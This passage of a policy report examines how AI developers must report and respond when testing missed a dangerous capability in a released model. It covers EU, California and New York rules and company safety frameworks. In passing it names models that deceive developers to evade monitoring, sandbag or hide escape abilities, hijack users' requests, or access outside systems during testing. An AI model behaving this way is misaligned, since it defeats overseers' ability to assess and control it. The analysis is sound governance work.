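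The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that merely finds a dangerous ability in a released model therefore doesn't have to report it. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life also applies only after a critical safety incident.

The answer might be different if the model had underperformed on purpose. If it hid its ability to escape restrictions, the developer would have to decide whether a dangerous-capability evaluation counts as one of its "controls". The law excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, but a test of biological knowledge has a different purpose. There is a reasonable case for reporting, though a court might disagree.

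California's lawmakers seem to have wanted more reporting than they required. They wrote in the law's opening findings that timely reports would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. If a report is due only after harm, then for a danger that could kill thousands at once, the first reportable event may be the catastrophe itself. Waiting for harm has some advantages. It makes the duty easier to enforce, since a death is harder to dispute than a test result, and it spares officials many ambiguous findings.

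Other parts of SB 53 put some indirect pressure on the developer. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that honestly wrote at launch that its model couldn't help with weapons would be protected unless it repeated the claim after learning otherwise, but it could still stay silent. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework, so a promise there to halt sales or inform officials becomes enforceable. It has to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and these might include the finding if its staff use the same model.

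Employees can also warn the authorities themselves if the company doesn't. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised them.

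New York's RAISE Act will add a faster deadline from 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The act uses the same size limits and the same four kinds of incident, so it doesn't require a report of a harmless discovery either. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can consider additional reporting requirements when it makes rules, so it could require reports of missed capabilities without a new law.

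| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, for developers that signed | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Must a developer report a capability that has harmed no one? | Yes, if it undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | No, unless the model deceived its developer | No, unless the model deceived its developer |
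| Deadline for that report | A "reasonable" time, then five business days | None | None |
| Deadline after an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

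Neither state law allows officials to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Federal law could still override both states' laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 stops applying only to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In April 2026, the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the administration was promoting a single federal law to replace state laws. New York's statute still had its January start date when Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) was last verified, on 24 October.

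### What a post-mortem should establish

By the time a developer has confirmed a missed capability, it should know which change to the test revealed the capability. The post-mortem has to explain why nobody made that change before release. Suppose the model failed a hacking task with 2 million tokens and completed it with 50 million. If the testers didn't know that the larger budget would matter, the company needs to follow outside research more closely. If they knew but ran out of time before launch, a better test plan will help only if someone also has the authority to delay the launch. If a tester saw signs of the ability and a manager dismissed them, the company needs to fix how it handles warnings.

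O'Brien and colleagues recommend asking what caused the incident and why the company's earlier risk analysis didn't catch it. If the model was under-elicited, investigators should work out when the ability first appeared, because older models may have it too. They should also list every other model the company cleared with the same flawed test.

That last step can have legal consequences in Europe. The code of practice lets a developer skip some work for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "reference model". If the reference model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests showed, it may lose that status, and the developer can then no longer justify the skipped work for any model that relied on it. The developer has six months to find another reference model or complete that work, which is a long time to keep several models on sale based on a test it knows was wrong.

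The company should then check that its new procedure works. It can start by running the revised test on the old model, but the testers already know what to look for. A more convincing check would be to give the procedure to a team that hasn't heard about the discovery and see whether they find the ability.

The board and any independent body that oversees the company need the full post-mortem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that auditors or even competitors check its accuracy, since competitors understand the technology best. They point out that government bodies investigate accidents in aviation and chemical manufacturing, where the company involved doesn't make the final decision about what went wrong. Customers and the public could receive a shorter version that explains the mistake but leaves out the technique.

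European signatories must give the AI Office a root cause analysis only after a serious incident, and it focuses on the outputs that led to the harm. For a capability that has caused no harm, the updated Model Report must include some of the same information. The developer must explain why it changed the report, how it drew out the model's abilities, and the results of each relevant evaluation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can judge the results.

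A frank explanation may be risky for the company. The code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could do, so a company that admits in its post-mortem to skipping a well-known technique also admits to a breach. The code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it has no similar statement about correcting a Model Report. Adding one would give company lawyers less reason to keep the explanation vague.

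### Telling other developers

A technique that reveals a hidden ability in one company's model may work on another's, because leading developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. The first developer to find the problem may therefore be the only one that knows several products are affected.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two existing arrangements as templates. The first is the information sharing and analysis centre, a non-profit group through which companies in some industries exchange intelligence about attackers. It would suit a warning about people trying to misuse a technique. The second, coordinated disclosure, fits better when the danger comes from the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, is another possible channel.

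Competition makes sharing this information harder than it is in ordinary software security. A prompting method that makes a model better at designing pathogens may also make it better at designing medicines, so a company might prefer to keep the method from its rivals. Companies that do share must also comply with competition law and protect trade secrets. O'Brien and colleagues think rivals may need outside incentives, such as regulation, to cooperate.

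The first warning to other developers can be as short as "Retest your models on virology with at least 50 million tokens and several attempts." This would let them look for the problem without receiving the dangerous answers or the full technique. If a developer found nothing, the one that sent the warning could share more with a few named specialists.

In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the model that hijacks other users' requests, the company also gives other developers the details and asks them all to accept temporary limits. Until a test for the behaviour exists, they would remove internet access from any existing model that took more than 70% as much computing power to train as the hijacking model, and they would release no new models of that size. They would share the cost of designing the test. The limits would probably restrict some harmless models, and rivals might suspect the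 company of trying to slow them down. But the limits would protect the public during the weeks when nobody can tell which models are dangerous.

A warning may also create legal duties for the company that receives it. Under the European code, a developer may have to update its own Model Report after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, or after any development that suggests its assessment was inaccurate. A signatory that used the same tests as a competitor would struggle to argue that its own results were still sound once the competitor had explained how those tests failed.

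Authorities could warn other developers without revealing which company had made the discovery, but neither California's law nor New York's provides for sending incident reports to other developers. California can forward the reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, and New York can forward them to other government bodies. Officials would still need to hear about the finding if a developer had published the weights of an affected model, because the developer could no longer withdraw the copies and the government might have to prepare for their misuse.

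## What do developers promise now, and can the promises be relied on?

In the United States, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a released model mostly decides for itself what to do. California's SB 53 doesn't require the company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already on sale. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the policy group ARI, gives this as one reason not to use the law nationwide. But large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish under the law, so the wording of a voluntary promise can have legal consequences.

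### How Anthropic's promise changed

Clause (2d) lasted 13 months. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a general rule for any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards the company couldn't apply immediately. The company rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, contains neither the clause nor the rule.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2026) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
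|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | Tests missed an ability in a released model | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards it doesn't have | No specific trigger |
| First step | Stop taking new customers | Add interim measures as safe as the full standard | Anthropic chooses |
| If that isn't enough | Not stated | Withdraw the model | Anthropic may pause, but doesn't have to |
| Who decides | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
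| Promise to customers | "Transparency and support" | None specific | None specific |
| Review afterwards | Post-mortem after an emergency | None specific | Risk Reports discuss changes in safeguards |

The 2024 version was in some ways stricter than the original, because "minimum" safeguards were no longer enough to keep a model on sale. It also named the people responsible. But it dropped the automatic halt on new customers, the promises to customers and the post-mortem.

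Critics on the forum LessWrong objected in 2024 mainly to the longer testing interval and the vaguer thresholds. These objections also matter for withdrawal, because a rule on withdrawing a model has no effect until somebody concludes that the model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, however, concluded from a review of its first year under the policy that its rules needed more flexibility.

In version 2, Anthropic also promised to run exercises and write procedures for several kinds of incident, including a severe jailbreak of a released model. The jailbreak procedures had to include restricting access in "safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". Version 3.4 contains neither these promises nor the term "safety emergency", though Anthropic may still run the exercises. Anthropic also dropped a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection,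 although it has since made separate promises to officials as part of Fable 5's return.

### What version 3.4 would require

Suppose someone discovers that an older Claude model, sold without biology filters, can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, for models with this ability, and expects to do so whatever its competitors do. This most naturally means that the older model would have to get those safeguards. But the policy sets no deadline for adding them and doesn't require the company to stop selling the model in the meantime.

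None of the four thresholds in Version 3.4 covers helping users break into computer networks, the ability at issue when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic has also narrowed its general description of catastrophic risk, dropping the 2023 figures for deaths and damage. The description now refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

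Anthropic covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy California's SB 53. The framework also covers weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it has its own tiers for judging how capable a model is. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it also describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. Under SB 53, though, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm. If Anthropic uses the term the same way, a hacking ability that nobody has yet misused could fall outside both the incident plan and the thresholds of the main policy.

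Having two documents also affects enforcement. Anthropic notes in version 3.4 that the main policy doesn't try to cover every legal obligation and that the company handles SB 53 separately. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the main policy.

The public could wait months to hear about the discovery. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. If Anthropic had discovered on 16 July an ability its tests had missed, it could have left the discovery out of that report, and the next one isn't due until mid-February 2027. Customers might learn nothing for those seven months unless the company chose to tell them or a law required it to.

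Anthropic did add firmer commitments that depend on competitors, but they would rarely help with a late discovery. They cover three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
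| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. A model could give excellent advice on pathogens without coming near either level. Only the third commitment would then apply, and only if a competitor had already built a better safeguard.

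The newer policy has better internal checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so a small group of executives would find it harder to keep a bad result to themselves. Staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review. If Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the trust and the board must both approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

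### What other developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and nine address when or how often they test. Most of the halting conditions apply to models not yet released, and few cover models that customers already use.

The table uses the passages METR quotes, except in Anthropic's row, which describes version 3.4. "None quoted" means only that METR's comparison has no passage on the point.

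| Company | Re-testing a released model | Response to a late discovery | Power to restrict or withdraw | Who decides | What it publishes or reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed schedule | No specific procedure | Free to pause deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | After a significant update or a change such as new fine-tuning access | None quoted | An advisory group can recommend different conditions for release | Chief executive or a delegate | Tests, results and reasoning for major releases |
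| Google DeepMind | When a new version is meaningfully more capable | May revise its safety case | None quoted for a model already on sale | An unnamed "governance function" | Aims to tell governments about serious risks it hasn't reduced |
| Meta | None quoted | None quoted for a model already on sale | Won't release a model at "high" risk | A leadership team | None quoted |
| xAI | None quoted | May act on an imminent threat | May cut off users or shut the system down temporarily | Designated "risk owners" | May notify law enforcement |
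| Microsoft | At least every six months | Deeper tests if the first ones show frontier abilities | Will pause deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Abilities, limits, tests and risk class |
| Amazon | Before a major update | Incident procedures for reported problems | None quoted for a model already on sale | Senior leadership | Test information at launch |

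Microsoft has the most useful rule on re-testing. Every six months it tests specifically for gains from fine-tuning and new tools, which are among the most likely ways for a missed ability to come to light. The weak point is that a quick initial assessment decides which models are tested further. If that assessment also fails to draw out the ability, the model won't get the deeper tests. The South Korean company Naver, which is not in the table, comes closest to Anthropic's original schedule. It aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

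In a passage METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world. But its reasons for testing again are new models, updates and changes in how it offers a model. None of these clearly requires a new test when an outside researcher finds a better way to prompt a model that OpenAI hasn't changed for months.

xAI has the most explicit language on shutting down a model, and it also mentions a post-mortem. However, it only says that it "may" take these steps, so it could do nothing and still keep its word. One of its conditions for release is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That measures how often the model refuses. A model with a dangerous ability and good manners would meet the condition, until somebody found a way round the refusals.

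Several companies also judge their own models partly by what others have released. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an ability that a competitor's model also has might not count. Google DeepMind can accept its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

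Such comparisons make sense when a dangerous ability is available everywhere, because one company's restrictions would then protect few people. But if three developers discover the same missed ability in the same month, each could justify selling its model by pointing out that the other two are still selling theirs.

Some of these frameworks have changed since METR's comparison. In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It applies to the models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) said its older *Preparedness Framework*, the source of most of the row above, was still the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* too.

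### Why a developer might not act on its own bad news

A developer can care about safety and still have poor incentives. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use a released model to cause $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. The developer would probably pay only part of that, because victims would have to show that the damage would not have happened without the model and that the developer was legally responsible for what the user did. If it paid a tenth, its own expected loss would be $10 million.

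| Measure | Cost to the developer | Cost to customers | Expected damage prevented | Developer's share of that damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off until a permanent fix is ready | $60 million | $20 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Add a filter that stops 90% of the misuse | $5 million | $1 million | $90 million | $9 million |

If no filter is available, switching the model off is worth it for society, since it prevents $100 million in expected damage at a total cost of $80 million. But the developer would spend $60 million to save itself $10 million. A good filter removes this conflict because it saves the developer at least as much as it costs and is better for everyone else than a shutdown.

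These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer will often have good commercial reasons to add a safeguard it has already built. Its promise matters most when the dangerous ability is in a field that nobody has filtered before and the only safe response is to block a whole subject or withdraw the model.

Competition makes withdrawing a model more expensive. A business that switches to another company's model during a three-week shutdown may never come back, and the developer then loses years of fees instead of weeks. Customers add to the pressure, and those who depend on the model most will complain the loudest. The people a shutdown protects don't complain, because they don't know they are in danger.

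The risk estimate is itself a problem, because nobody can measure such a small probability. If executives in the example put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, even the filter would cost more than it saves the company, $5 million against $0.9 million. An optimistic executive could reach an estimate that low without lying. Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic to reach conclusions of that kind.

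Most companies in the table leave the decision to executives who are also responsible for the business. At Amazon, a report that a model has crossed a threshold goes to the security chief, the lawyers and the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, who has the most obvious conflict of interest. Microsoft's executives also have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk. That is a reasonable question, but they have to compare a guess about the risk with benefits that include measurable sales.

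Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that competition can lower safety standards but thinks it can also raise them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practices, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

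Concern for reputation could plausibly make developers keep promises when outsiders can see the results, such as published reports or a testing programme. It is a much weaker incentive when tests have missed a dangerous ability and only the developer knows about it. A company that quietly ignores the discovery loses no recruits, while one that announces it and withdraws a popular model will get bad headlines first and perhaps some credit later.

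### The case for looser promises

Defenders of looser frameworks argue that a fixed rule can force a shutdown that protects nobody. The shutdown of Fable 5 partly supports their argument, because a company free to choose its response might have added a filter and kept the service running.

A related argument is that a company can safely wait and see if it runs the model itself. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of OpenAI's 2025 changes considered weapons and hacking misuse relatively low-stakes for models offered through an API, because the developer can withdraw a model that people clearly misuse, and small-scale misuse will probably come first. This argument is stronger for hacking, where many attackers start with minor crimes and leave traces, than for pathogens, where the first misuse anyone notices could be the outbreak. The critic also found it very unclear how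 much assurance OpenAI's safeguards had to provide, which makes it harder to know when a company has waited too long.

The need for flexibility is also a weak argument against clause (2d), because the clause left almost every decision to Anthropic apart from the halt on new customers.

Anthropic gives a different reason for the 2026 rewrite. It argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for, so it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

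The argument about rivals applies best to pauses in training. GovAI records that under the earlier versions Anthropic had committed to pausing both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. A long pause in development could leave a company far behind. But restricting one released model doesn't stop the company's research, and if customers move to one of its older models, the company keeps much of its income. The argument is therefore a good reason to reconsider the promise to stop training, but it only weakly supports having no procedure for when tests turn out to have missed something.

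Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that staff can report a high risk more honestly when doing so no longer forces a pause, and this argument has some merit. A promise that a company will break under pressure can be worse than none, because customers and governments plan around it. But an honest report of a danger doesn't remove it, and people can respond only if they hear about it in time. A better compromise would require a company that discovers a danger after release to take small, quick steps, such as closing sign-ups and telling the board within a day, and leave the expensive decisions open. Those steps are small enough that nobody would have much reason to hide the result.

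In April 2026, after readers questioned the new version of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. This answers the worry that the policy might discourage caution, but it doesn't give customers or regulators anything to hold the company to.

### What developers did in 2026

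The best evidence that a developer will publish bad news about itself is Anthropic's August Risk Report. The company's biology filters had an 11-month gap on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models to help train them. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages. Anthropic admitted that before it closed the gap in April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors supplying the contractors.

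The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those 11 months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. A search on this scale was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. A developer would have no transcripts to search for customers who had asked it to store nothing.

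As far as the coverage shows, Anthropic published all this without any outsider having exposed it, which counts in favour of Risk Reports. But the report appeared about four months after the company closed the gap. The problem was in an internal system and no customer lost a service, so the disclosure caused Anthropic some embarrassment but lost it little revenue.

Several developers also held back models they hadn't yet released. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test, and that OpenAI was tightening its controls. In the autumn, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon, both before general release.

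Anthropic followed on 30 November by delaying a new model six weeks because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough for a model that capable, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited its own employees' use of the model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

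No commitment to competitors appears to have forced this decision, so it is evidence that a company with a flexible policy will sometimes choose caution. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue "at many points" for its mission, and a six-week delay to a leading model supports this claim.

A delay before release is weaker evidence of what a developer would do about a model already on sale, because the delay breaks no customer's product. Anthropic acted differently in June, when, by the government's account, it refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. It also thought the June finding was minor, whereas it agreed with the concern in November. But a company is more likely to think a finding is minor when accepting it would mean cutting off customers.

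The restraint may also depend on what rivals do. CyberScoop reports that Amodei meant the pause partly to encourage other companies to call for a wider one, and that he suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it. He wants legislation that would require developers to have matching safeguards before training or releasing new models, and would let a federal body decide when a pause is necessary. If every developer had to stop under the same conditions, none would lose customers to the others by stopping.

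Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If a danger is discovered after release, this access could help more than another promise from the company. Evaluators who work inside a developer can try new techniques on models without the public filters, and they have no sales targets to meet. They might also learn of a worrying result before executives have decided how to describe it. How much this helps customers will depend on whether the evaluators may tell anyone outside the company when they think a model should not stay on sale.
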